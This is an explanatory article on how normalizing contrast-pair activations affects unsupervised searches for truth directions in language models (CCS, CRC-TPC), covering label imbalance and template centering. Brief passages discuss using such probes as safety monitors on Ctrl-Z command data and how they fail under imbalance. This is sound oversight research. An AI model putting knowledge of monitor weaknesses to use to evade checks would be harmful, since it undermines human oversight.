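# Normalizing contrast-pair activations and its effect on finding truth directions

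## What are contrast pairs, and why are their activations normalized?

A contrast pair is two texts made by appending opposite answers to the same question, so that one text is true and the other false. Researchers run both texts through a language model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and study how they differ between the two texts. They hope to find a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which statements are true. Before searching, they normalize the activations, at minimum by subtracting an average. Which average they subtract, and whether they also rescale the activations, affects whether the search finds a direction that tracks truth or some other feature of the text.

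### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, informally describes this list as a vector summary of the text so far, which every layer updates. Most researchers studying truth directions use the activations at the last token, where the text is complete.

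A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector w of length one, and the dot product of w with an activation is a single number, the projection, which measures how far the activation lies along w. A linear probe is a small classifier built on such a projection. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case in which Bürger and colleagues recorded activations while models processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to predict which were true. At layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some further processing, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous statements.

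That probe needed labels from people, who make mistakes and do not know the answers to some of the questions that matter most. A probe trained on human labels may also end up tracking what people believe. Because of these worries, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth directions using only unlabeled activations, and contrast pairs made this workable.

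### One pair, two differences

For the question "Is a cat a mammal?", the first text of the contrast pair, x+, is "Is a cat a mammal? Yes", and the second, x-, is "Is a cat a mammal? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues appended "positive" and "negative" to a question about the review's sentiment.

The two texts share everything up to the answer, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what the model has computed about cats and mammals. Burns and colleagues point to two salient differences that remain. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. The "Yes" text is true in the cat example, but the "No" text would be true for "Is a cat a reptile?" Normalization relies on the answer-word difference being the same in every pair while the sign of the truth difference depends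 on the correct answer.

The answer word is probably the larger of the two effects. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use the same construction with Llama 3.1 models. They give this as their reason for normalizing, though they describe it as likely and do not measure it. Vicidomini measured a related effect in pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. When the differing word was the last token, its identity alone slightly predicted truth, with AUC averaging 0.534 across six models at the embedding layer, before the models had computed anything from context. Adding a period, so that both texts ended in the same token, lowered AUC to 0.500.

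### Principal components, rank and explained variance share

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) defines the first component as the unit direction with the largest variance of projections. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

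Suppose there are four pairs, and that their difference vectors (the activation on x+ minus the activation on x-) have only two coordinates:

| Pair | Difference vector | Projection on (1, 1)/√2 | Projection on (1, -1)/√2 | True text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2√2 | √2 | x+ |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 2√2 | -√2 | x- |
| 3 | (-1, -3) | -2√2 | √2 | x+ |
| 4 | (-3, -1) | -2√2 | -√2 | x- |

The average is (0, 0), and both original coordinates have the same variance, 5. The variance is 8 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and 2 along the other diagonal. These diagonals are the two principal components. Components are ranked from highest to lowest variance, and a component's explained variance share is its variance divided by the total. The first component therefore has rank 1 and a share of 80%, and the second has rank 2 and a share of 20%.

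In this example, the sign of the second component perfectly separates pairs whose x+ is true from pairs whose x+ is false. The component that best separates these two groups is the truth component. A method that uses only the top component would classify two of the four pairs correctly, no better than guessing, even though the activations contain enough information to classify all four. The sign of each PCA component is also arbitrary, because multiplying a direction by -1 doesn't change the variance along it, so PCA doesn't determine which end means "true".

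### Two searches that use no labels

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) as their main method. It trains a linear probe that turns an activation φ(x) into a probability of being true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction to be learned, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of a sum of two terms:

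- consistency: [p(x+) - (1 - p(x-))]²
- confidence: min{p(x+), p(x-)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, it allows a useless solution in which every text gets 0.5, which the confidence term penalizes. A pair scored (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0 + 0.01, a pair scored (0.5, 0.5) has 0 + 0.25, and a pair scored (0.9, 0.9) has 0.64 + 0.81. The confidence term alone would also fail, because it is zero when every text gets 0. The minimum in this term also slightly biases the loss toward low probabilities. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) removed this bias in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by making the term symmetric. To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x+) and 1 - p(x-) and outputs "Yes" if the result exceeds 0.5.

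This loss has no term for truth. A probe that gives every text ending in "Yes" a probability near 1 and every text ending in "No" a probability near 0 is both consistent and confident, but its output depends only on the last word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) lists the answer-word direction and the truth direction as the two obvious ways to satisfy CCS. Without normalization, the answer-word direction is easier to find than the truth direction.

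The second method, CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component), needs no training at all:

1. Build the contrast pairs and record the activation on the last token of each text, at one chosen layer.
2. Normalize the x+ activations and the x- activations separately.
3. Subtract, pair by pair, to get one difference vector for each question.
4. Compute the top principal component of the difference vectors.
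5. Project each difference vector onto that component, and put positive values in one group and negative values in the other.
6. Decide which group means "x+ is true".

The last step needs outside information. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, for CCS as well, so both methods used a few bits of supervision at the end. They describe a way to avoid this in principle, using the model's judgment of "A and B" statements. CRC-TPC came within about a percentage point of CCS in their average results, which is surprising because it doesn't use logical consistency.

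### Why variance resembles consistency

Part of the explanation is a textbook identity. Fix a direction w, and let A be the projection of the activation on x+ and B the projection of the activation on x-. The difference vector then projects to A - B. Write A' and B' for A and B with their means subtracted:

Var(A - B) = E[(A' - B')²] = E[A'²] + E[B'²] - 2E[A'B'] = Var(A) + Var(B) - 2Cov(A, B)

EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, used this identity to argue that CRC-TPC is better motivated than it first appears. The first two terms resemble a measure of confidence because they are large when projections lie far from their average, where a probe would give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The last term resembles a measure of consistency because it adds to the total when A and B move in opposite directions, so that a statement scores high when its negation scores low.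 If A' and B' are each +1 or -1 with equal frequency, the variance of the difference is 4 when they always disagree, 2 when they are unrelated, and 0 when they always agree.

The resemblance is imperfect because variance has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. If a truth direction has Var(A) = Var(B) = 1 and Cov(A, B) = -1, which is perfect opposition, the variance of the difference is 4. If another direction has Var(A) = Var(B) = 10 and Cov(A, B) = 7, the variance of the difference is 10 + 10 - 14 = 6. PCA ranks this direction above the truth direction, even though the two texts mostly agree along it, which makes it a poor candidate for truth. For this reason, Schouten and Bloem (2025) argue in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that a search should measure contrast relative to the variance already present. Dividing by Var(A) + Var(B) gives the truth direction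 a score of 2, the highest possible, and the other direction a score of 0.3.

CCS partly shares this weakness. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b after removing either the confidence term or the consistency term from the loss. On statements about which country a city is in, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. On film reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while probes trained on consistency alone had almost no similarity to the leading components. In practice, then, CCS largely searches for high variance. EleutherAI's tests also support this, since the variance term helped and the consistency term hurt when results were averaged over all layers, although every effect was small.

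### An additive model of a contrast pair

A simple model makes it possible to work out what each kind of normalization does. For pair i, write the two activations as

φ(x+) = c_i + a + s_i t

φ(x-) = c_i - a - s_i t

The vector c_i is the content that the two texts share. The vector a is the answer-word offset, the same for every pair that uses the same template and answers. The vector t is the truth vector, and s_i is +1 if x+ is the true text and -1 if x- is. Averaging the two lines gives c_i, so the pair average contains neither the answer word nor truth. Subtracting them gives the difference vector:

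d_i = 2a + 2 s_i t + r_i

The last term, r_i, is any difference between the two activations that the first two terms don't capture. In an ideal dataset, it would be zero.

Other papers describe closely related models. Schouten and Bloem describe an ideal case in which x+ and x- differ only by a multiple of a single vector. Laurito and colleagues write the difference as an answer-word offset, plus or minus a truth feature, plus interaction terms. An interaction term arises when the language model has a separate direction for a combination of features, such as "ends in Yes" together with some property of the question. The property cancels in the difference because it is the same in both texts, but the combination does not. Here, interaction terms are part of r_i.

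Using one vector t for all pairs is a simplification, and it can be a rough one. On 45 common facts, Vicidomini's single axis for the model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUC of 0.938, against 0.989 for a probe that could use every dimension. On a mixture of two broader datasets, the axis fell to 0.638, while the full probe still reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes most of the extra gap to the truth direction varying with the subject matter. Negation caused a larger failure. An axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.079 on negated ones, so it got nearly all of them backwards. A single vector is therefore safest for questions of one kind, phrased in one way.

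### What normalization is meant to remove

For example, let a = (3, 0), t = (0, 1) and r_i = 0 in this model. Every difference vector is then (6, 2) or (6, -2), depending on which text is true. These vectors all point mainly in the answer-word direction, so a classifier that checked the sign of the first coordinate would answer "Yes" to every question. If x+ is true in half of the pairs, the average difference is (6, 0). Subtracting it removes the answer-word component and leaves only the truth component, (0, 2) or (0, -2).

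Burns and colleagues do this by centering each side of the pair separately:

normalized φ(x+) = φ(x+) - μ+

normalized φ(x-) = φ(x-) - μ-

where μ+ is the mean of all x+ activations and μ- the mean of all x- activations. There have to be two means. A single mean taken over all texts would cancel when the two activations are subtracted, and the offset 2a would survive untouched. In the model, with x+ true in half of the pairs, the two means differ by 2a plus the average of r_i, so the normalized difference vector is 2 s_i t plus whatever part of r_i varies from pair to pair. This last part is why Farquhar and colleagues describe normalization as removing the contrast-pair feature only partly.

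Normalization helps CCS directly, because the "Yes" and "No" texts no longer form two separate clusters for the probe to find. It affects PCA on the difference vectors only when researchers pool several templates, as Burns and colleagues did with about nine for each dataset. With a single template, subtracting the means shifts every difference vector by the same constant, which has no variance, so the principal components stay the same. With several templates, different answer words produce different offsets, and without the subtraction, the differences among those offsets add to the variance.

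Per-template mean subtraction addresses this by applying the two formulas above to each template separately. Variance scaling then divides the centered activations by a measure of their spread. Burns and colleagues included this step but considered it less essential. Laurito and colleagues introduced cluster-wise normalization, which groups the pairs by their pair averages, then centers and scales x+ and x- within each group. This can also remove offsets that differ between kinds of question.

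## What does subtracting template means remove, and when does it remove truth?

Per-template mean subtraction centers x+ and x- separately, but CRC-TPC only uses the difference between them. For a method like that, the two subtractions amount to one. Writing d̄ for the average difference vector,

(φ(x+) - μ+) - (φ(x-) - μ-) = (φ(x+) - φ(x-)) - (μ+ - μ-) = d_i - d̄

The last step holds because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences. Centering each side and then taking differences therefore gives the same vectors as taking differences and then centering them.

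### One template

With one template, normalizing beforehand makes no difference to the components that ordinary PCA finds, because ordinary PCA subtracts d̄ anyway.

The gain is over uncentered PCA, which ranks directions by their average squared projection, also called the second moment. For a projection z,

E[z²] = Var(z) + (E[z])²

If all the difference vectors have the same large component along a direction, an uncentered analysis ranks that direction high even though the vectors don't vary along it. The answer-word offset 2a contributes such a constant component.

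Subtraction also sets the zero point, which matters because CRC-TPC sorts pairs by the sign of their projection. If a = (3, 2), t = (0, 1) and r_i = 0 in the additive model, every difference vector is (6, 6) or (6, 2). The top principal component is the second coordinate axis with or without normalization, because the vectors vary only along it. But the raw projections are 6 and 2, both positive, so the sign test would put every pair in the same group. In a balanced dataset the average difference vector is (6, 4), and subtracting it changes the projections to 2 and -2.

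CCS applies its probe to each text separately, so normalization changes its input even with a single template. It blocks the answer-word solution, in which the probe responds only to the last word. After centering, θ · φ(x+) and θ · φ(x-) each average zero over the dataset for every θ, so the sigmoid's input averages b for both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. The answer-word solution requires this input to be positive for every "Yes" text and negative for every "No" text, so b would have to be positive and negative at once.

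This rules out the perfect version of the answer-word solution. A lopsided version is still possible, in which many slightly positive numbers offset a few very negative ones. In a post about their paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that once the two means are equal, training with a convex loss (one with no false minima, such as that of logistic regression) cannot produce a classifier that tells "Yes" from "No" better than chance. For a linear classifier, this is because the slope of the loss at zero weights depends only on the two means. Both means are zero, so zero weights already minimize the loss. The CCS loss isn't convex, so this guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

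EleutherAI took a related step in its successor to CCS. It used the LEACE algorithm to erase linearly readable information about which side of the pair an activation came from and which paraphrase of the question produced it.

### Several templates

Researchers often pool several phrasings of the same task, and then it matters which average they subtract. Pooled centering uses one μ+ and one μ- for the whole collection, whereas per-template centering uses a pair for each template. The law of total variance shows what separates them. If z is the projection of a difference vector on some direction w, and T is the template it came from, then

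Var(z) = E[Var(z | T)] + Var(E[z | T])

E[Var(z | T)] is the average variance within a template, and Var(E[z | T]) is the variance between the template means. Pooled centering changes neither. Per-template centering sets every template's mean to zero, which removes the between-template variance for every direction w and leaves the within-template variance unchanged.

After pooled centering, the means of K templates can still differ along up to K - 1 directions. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompts for most datasets, so in a pooled analysis, differences in wording alone could produce up to 12 directions that rank ahead of the truth direction.

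An example with made-up numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the difference vectors have four parts, all at right angles to one another:

- an answer-word offset of 10, the same in every pair;
- a template offset of +3 for one template and -3 for the other, so that the two differ by 6, with both templates equally common;
- truth, which is +1 when x+ is the true text and -1 when it isn't, with half the pairs of each template in either group;
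- everything else, with mean 0 and variance 0.5.

The table gives the average squared projection along each direction, which equals the variance once the data have mean zero.

| Analysis | Answer word | Template | Truth | Other | Total | Truth's share | Truth's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No centering | 100 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 110.5 | 0.9% | 3 |
| Pooled centering | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5% | 2 |
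| Per-template centering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 1 |

Without centering, a classifier built on the top direction would answer "Yes" to every question, and after pooled centering it would sort the pairs by template. In both cases it would be right half the time. It would classify by truth only if each template were centered separately.

Truth has a variance of 1 in every row, so its share rises from under 1% to two thirds only because the total shrinks. Subtraction can only shrink the parts that stay constant within a template. If the "other" variance were 1.5 instead of 0.5, truth would still come second after per-template centering, with a share of 40%. We would have to measure real models to know which case they resemble.

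Assuming that the directions are at right angles also makes the pooled analysis look better than it may be in practice. Suppose the template offset tilts 45 degrees toward the truth direction, with the other numbers unchanged. After pooled centering, the top component has a variance of 9.5 and mixes the two directions, though its sign still follows the template. The component that best separates true from false ranks third, below the "other" direction, with a variance of 0.47, or 4.5% of the total. Per-template centering still ranks the truth direction first, with 67% of the variance, because it removes the template offset whatever its direction.

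### When one answer is usually right

So far, x+ has been the true text in half of the pairs. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Angsten and Hays point out that the method's performance depends heavily on this balance. While trying to replicate the results of Burns and colleagues, they noticed that all the datasets in that work were balanced.

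The label balance p is the fraction of pairs in which x+, the "Yes" text, is true. It can be far from one half even though every contrast pair contains one true and one false text. For example, if the question is "Is this plan catastrophic?" and few of the plans are, the "No" text is true in nearly every pair, so p is close to 0.

In the additive model, s_i is +1 with frequency p and -1 with frequency 1 - p, so its average is 2p - 1. If r_i averages zero, the average difference vector is

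d̄ = 2a + 2(2p - 1)t

and it contains a share of truth whenever p isn't 0.5. Subtracting it leaves

d_i - d̄ = 4(1 - p)t + r_i when x+ is true

d_i - d̄ = -4p t + r_i when x+ is false

The variance of s_i is E[s_i²] - (E[s_i])² = 1 - (2p - 1)² = 4p(1 - p). The variance along the truth direction is therefore 4p(1 - p) times what it would be in a balanced dataset. This factor is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.96 at 0.6, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. It is the same for p and 1 - p, so it is also 0.36 at p = 0.1.

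Moderate imbalance therefore removes little of truth's variance, while severe imbalance removes most of it. In the worked example, truth has a variance of 4p(1 - p) after per-template centering, against 0.5 for everything else, so it no longer has the largest variance once p passes about 0.85. Its share of the total variance is 42% at p = 0.9 and 7% at p = 0.99. If the strongest competing feature has ρ times the variance that truth would have in balanced data, truth stays first until p reaches (1 + √(1 - ρ))/2. For ρ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.97, so truth can stay first despite a lot of imbalance when its variance in balanced data would be much larger than any other feature's.

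Angsten and Hays accurately describe the subtraction as erroneously stripping away the average truth component, but skipping the subtraction wouldn't solve the problem. Unlabeled activations reveal only the sum 2a + 2(2p - 1)t, not how much of it comes from the answer word and how much from truth. When p = 1, every difference vector is 2a + 2t plus noise. "Ends in Yes" and "is true" then coincide in every pair, so no analysis of those pairs alone could tell them apart. Leaving the mean in place keeps the truth offset, but it also keeps an answer-word offset that may be many times larger.

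Pooling can hide the problem. If one template has p = 0.9 and another, equally common, has p = 0.1, the collection is balanced, but per-template centering subtracts each template's own average, so the factor is 0.36 in both. This can happen when templates belong to different question sets, but not when every template covers the same balanced set of questions with the same order of answers.

### From lost variance to wrong answers

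Smaller variance makes the truth direction harder to find. The two groups of pairs also no longer lie at equal distances from zero, which would be a problem even for a researcher who knew the right direction.

If we scale positions along the truth direction so that pairs in a balanced set lie at +1 and -1, centering puts pairs whose x+ is true at 2(1 - p) and the others at -2p. The groups are always 2 apart, but as p rises above 0.5, the larger group moves closer to the classifier's threshold at zero. The table adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and assumes that the direction is exactly right.

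| p | Truth variance factor | Position when x+ is true | Position when x+ is false | Accuracy, threshold at 0 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | +1.00 | -1.00 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | +0.40 | -1.60 | 83.0% | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | +0.20 | -1.80 | 69.0% | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | +0.02 | -1.98 | 52.1% | 0.998 |

AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which subtracting a constant preserves. Accuracy drops sharply, and nearly all the errors fall on the majority. At p = 0.9, about 34% of the majority pairs end up on the wrong side of zero and accuracy is 69%, while answering "Yes" every time would score 90%. If a monitor used this method to check whether actions were safe, and 90% of them were, it would raise false alarms on about a third of the safe ones.

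This can happen without noise, because pairs also differ in how strongly the model separates the true text from the false one. Angsten and Hays illustrate the result with diagrams of a few pairs. Suppose three pairs have truth differences of -6, -1 and +1, and x+ is true only in the last. The signs are all correct before subtraction. The average is -2, and subtracting it gives -4, +1 and +3. The middle pair has flipped, so accuracy falls to two thirds even though the direction is perfect. More generally, if the majority group makes up a share p of the pairs and both groups have the same average strength, a majority pair flips when its own strength is less than 2p - 1 times that average. At p = 0.6, only majority pairs below 20% of the average flip. At p = 0.9, those below 80% flip, which could easily be a large part of the dataset.

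### What happened in experiments

Angsten and Hays tested CCS on some of the models and datasets from the original work. They removed questions with one of the two answers to create a chosen imbalance, and centered the activations without rescaling them. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, accuracy and AUC both fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text implies another, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. They were surprised by how robust CCS was on some datasets, but judged the declines large and consistent enough to hamper real applications.

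The fall in AUC is more informative because a shifted threshold can't lower AUC, as the table above shows. The probe's direction must have become worse as well, so both mechanisms seem to be at work. The order of the two datasets is harder to explain. Burns and colleagues suspected that correct and incorrect answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks such as sentiment classification. By the variance argument, the truth signal should then last longer on IMDB than on RTE, but the opposite happened. Perhaps CCS has more accuracy to lose on a dataset where it starts out well, but two datasets are too few to settle this.

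The accuracy figures also depend on how researchers score these methods. The usual evaluation keeps the better of the two possible readings of a direction, so no probe can score below 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that randomly chosen probes scored this way averaged 75% on some easy datasets. If a trained probe's accuracy falls toward 75% on such a dataset, training may have contributed nothing.

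In a newer test, Canavan and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each paired with a solution written by a language model. The text asks whether the solution is correct. They varied the proportion of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured AUC on a separate test set. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, both did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. The simple model doesn't predict this difference, because 4p(1 - p) is zero in both cases.

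A likely weakness in the formula is its assumption that every pair has the same truth vector. Suppose instead that pair i has its own strength m_i, so that its difference vector contains 2 s_i m_i t, and that m_i has mean m̄ and variance v in both groups. The variance of s_i m_i is then

4p(1 - p) m̄² + v

Imbalance shrinks only the part that depends on m̄. Even when p is 0 or 1, the pairs remain spread out along the truth direction, because the model represents some solutions as more clearly right or wrong than others. PCA could pick up that spread, and the resulting direction could rank new solutions well. If wrong solutions range from absurd to nearly correct while correct ones look much alike, v would be larger in an all-incorrect training set, which would explain the asymmetry. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results. Angsten and Hays claim that a completely imbalanced dataset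 leaves no way to distinguish true from false. That holds for sorting the training pairs by sign, but it may not hold for ranking other questions with the direction learned from those pairs.

AUC doesn't measure whether a probe's threshold is right, so the good GSM8K scores don't show that such a probe would give correct yes-or-no answers. Normalization also doesn't explain the PCA results, because with one template, ordinary PCA finds the same direction with or without it.

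Canavan and colleagues also used Ctrl-Z, a collection of command sequences that are either safe or malicious, with training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that used the training set exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 on the 8B model. Ctrl-Z is closer to a realistic use than film reviews are, but it is weaker evidence about imbalance because scores were already low on the balanced version. Canavan and colleagues attribute those low scores to other salient features, such as the length of the answer.

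### Which questions supply the means?

A trained probe needs centered activations for new questions too, which requires choosing which questions to average over. Burns and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training and 40% for testing. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of errors in their published code, the code normalizes before the split, so the test questions contribute to the means. When Burns and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, they normalized each dataset separately, so the means for the test dataset came from its own questions.

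The bug list calls normalizing before the train/test split bad practice that could cause overfitting. This leaks no labels, and with balanced data the two sets should have nearly the same means, so it probably had little effect on the published accuracies. The bigger consequence is practical, because when a probe relies on the test set's own means, each answer depends on which other questions are in the batch. A batch containing a single question would center to exactly zero.

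Canavan and colleagues took their means from the training set, which avoids this but makes the threshold depend on the balance of the training questions. In the noisy example above, accuracy is higher when the means come from a balanced set, whether that is the training set or the test set. If the training set is balanced and x+ is true for 90% of the test questions, accuracy stays at 97.7% with the training means but falls to 69.0% with the test means. If x+ is true for 90% of the training questions and the test set is balanced, accuracy is 82.8% with the training means and 97.7% with the test means.

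### Does balancing need labels?

Randomly swapping answer options can balance a dataset without ground-truth labels. Angsten and Hays argue that this is impossible and that CCS is therefore not truly unsupervised, which is too strong if taken literally. Suppose every question lists two numbered options in random order, such as "Choice 1: yes. Choice 2: no.", and x+ always ends in "choice 1". If "yes" is correct with probability p, then x+ is the true text with probability p/2 + (1 - p)/2 = 0.5. Burns and colleagues used this kind of random assignment in their topic-classification prompts, though there they needed the labels to pick one right and one wrong topic.

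The shuffle doesn't make the underlying ambiguity go away. Some texts now select "yes" and others "no", and the model may well represent that difference along a direction e of its own. With u_i = +1 when "yes" is choice 1 and -1 when it is choice 2, the difference vector becomes

d_i = 2a + 2u_i e + 2s_i t + r_i

Centering removes 2a but leaves both truth and e, the signal that the text selects "yes", at full variance. If "yes" is the correct answer to 90% of the questions, a probe that detects e agrees with truth in 90% of the pairs. The shuffle therefore preserves the truth signal but introduces a misleading one. This may still be an improvement if e is weak compared with truth. Having chosen "yes" plausibly affects the last token's activation less than the word "Yes" itself does, but someone would have to measure this.

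Rewording half of the questions in the negative, such as asking "Is this plan dangerous?" instead of "Is this plan safe?", has the same problem as the two opposite templates. Per-template centering treats each wording as a template with its own imbalance and removes the average truth offset from both. Pooled centering keeps that offset, but it also keeps the difference in wording. Vicidomini found that a truth axis fitted to affirmative statements ranked negated ones backwards, which is another reason for caution.

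These cases suggest that some outside information is necessary, though it can be much less than a label for every question. One option is to compute μ+ and μ- on a balanced reference set of easy questions with known answers, using the same template. Subtracting these means removes 2a and leaves 2 s_i t intact at any p. CCS can use the result directly, but PCA must be run without centering, because centering would subtract the average truth offset.

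This works only if the answer-word offset is the same for the reference questions and the target questions. In the worked example, the offset is 10 and truth is ±1, so a 10% error in the offset leaves a constant term with the same second moment as truth. The reference questions would need to resemble the target questions closely, which is a problem when people can't answer the target questions.

Canavan and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they did not test. A weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, supplies rough labels, and the researcher resamples the training set to balance them. Suppose p = 0.9 and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question. Drawing equal numbers of questions labeled "yes" and "no" lowers p to about 0.83, which raises the variance factor from 0.36 to 0.56. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, p falls to about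 0.66 and the factor rises to 0.90. These figures assume that the errors are random. If the classifier partly follows some other feature, that feature will be correlated with the rough labels in the resampled training set. Canavan and colleagues warn that salient features and unanswerable questions could both undermine the approach.

If the direction is good and only the threshold is off, knowing the proportion of questions for which "yes" is right is enough to correct the threshold. If that proportion is about 90%, we can move the threshold until 90% of the pairs lie above it, which raises accuracy in the noisy example from 69% to about 99%. Burns and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their zero-shot baseline, choosing the threshold that made half its answers "yes" and half "no", which improved its accuracy by about 5% on average. That adjustment assumes balanced questions, as mean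 subtraction does, so on an imbalanced dataset the baseline would need the same correction as the probe.

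## Where does truth rank among the components after mean subtraction?

Subtracting each template's mean activation removes larger sources of variance, which moves truth up the ranking. Whether truth ranks first depends on what else varies in a real model's activations. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by measuring how accurately a component can be used to answer questions.

### What the first accuracy figures showed

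In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested their methods on six language models and ten datasets, centering the activations for each prompt separately. The table gives average accuracies. Bimodal search, a second version of CRC, looks for a direction along which the difference vectors form two tight clusters. Logistic regression was trained with labels and serves as a ceiling.

| Model | CRC-TPC | Bimodal search | CCS | Logistic regression |
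|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 65.7% | 63.6% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 60.8% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 68.3% | 67.4% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 78.8% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 70.1% | 70.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 65.3% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the mean because its training data covered nine of the ten datasets.

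Judging by these averages, most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs. Ordinary PCA on the difference vectors (CRC-TPC) reaches 98% of the accuracy of CCS without a consistency loss. Guessing gives 50%, so it is fairer to compare accuracy above chance, which is 20.1 points for CRC-TPC and 21.2 for CCS, a ratio of 95%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the threshold rather than the CCS loss, since CCS learns a constant b that shifts its threshold, while CRC-TPC always splits the pairs at zero.

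Burns and colleagues concluded that truth often lies in a high-variance direction. The average accuracies support this, but they give little information about truth's rank. An average of 70% could mean that truth is the first component on every dataset, but that the models' activations don't clearly separate true from false answers on many questions. It could also mean that truth is first on half of the datasets, where the top component scores 90%, and lower down on the other half, where the top component scores 50%. The gap to logistic regression doesn't distinguish these cases, because that classifier received both activations from each pair and could use information that cancels in the difference.

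T0 gives the best hint that truth isn't always first. Its top component scored 14 points below bimodal search, which used the same difference vectors. Bimodal search splits the projections at zero and minimizes

[Var(projections below 0) + Var(projections above 0)] / Var(all projections)

This ratio is about 0.73 for a bell curve centered on zero and close to 0 for two tight clusters. Stretching the activations along a direction doesn't change the ratio. So T0 had directions that separated true from false well, and on at least some datasets they can't have been the directions with the most variance.

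Low CCS accuracy could also mean either that truth is in a lower component or that no single direction captures it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies, even at the best layer, of 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (judgments about which response is better). Another unsupervised method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, reached 77%, 91% and 68%. The information was apparently in the model, but these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

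### Scoring the components one at a time

Schouten and Bloem came much closer to measuring rank. They took mean-centered activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, computed the principal components of the difference vectors, and classified the pairs with each of the first five components in turn. They used nine datasets and read the activations at two positions. The first was the answer token, such as "positive". These are the accuracies there, in percent:

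| Dataset | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 47 | 53 | 45 | 57 |
| Spanish-English translations | 98 | 45 | 61 | 46 | 67 |
| Cities | 99 | 63 | 55 | 41 | 55 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 47 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 58 | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| EntailmentBank | 82 | 54 | 48 | 58 | 51 |
| SNLI | 77 | 59 | 77 | 60 | 56 |
| COPA | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
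| RTE | 49 | 68 | 60 | 53 | 58 |

Truth ranks first on six datasets. There, the first component scores at least 82% and no other component scores above 67%, so most of the usable signal is in the first component. Truth ranks second on RTE and on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

SNLI, another dataset about whether one text implies another, has a tie between the first and third components. This could happen if truth and some unrelated feature had almost the same variance. PCA would then be unable to separate them and might return two diagonals, truth plus the other feature and truth minus it. If both features only take the values +1 and -1, each diagonal follows truth in half the pairs and gives zero in the rest, so each scores 75%. A direction between the two diagonals would score 100%. This is only a guess about SNLI, but the best of 30 CCS runs reached 90%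 there, well above any single component.

The second position was the period after the answer:

| Dataset | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 | 51 | 56 | 58 | 61 |
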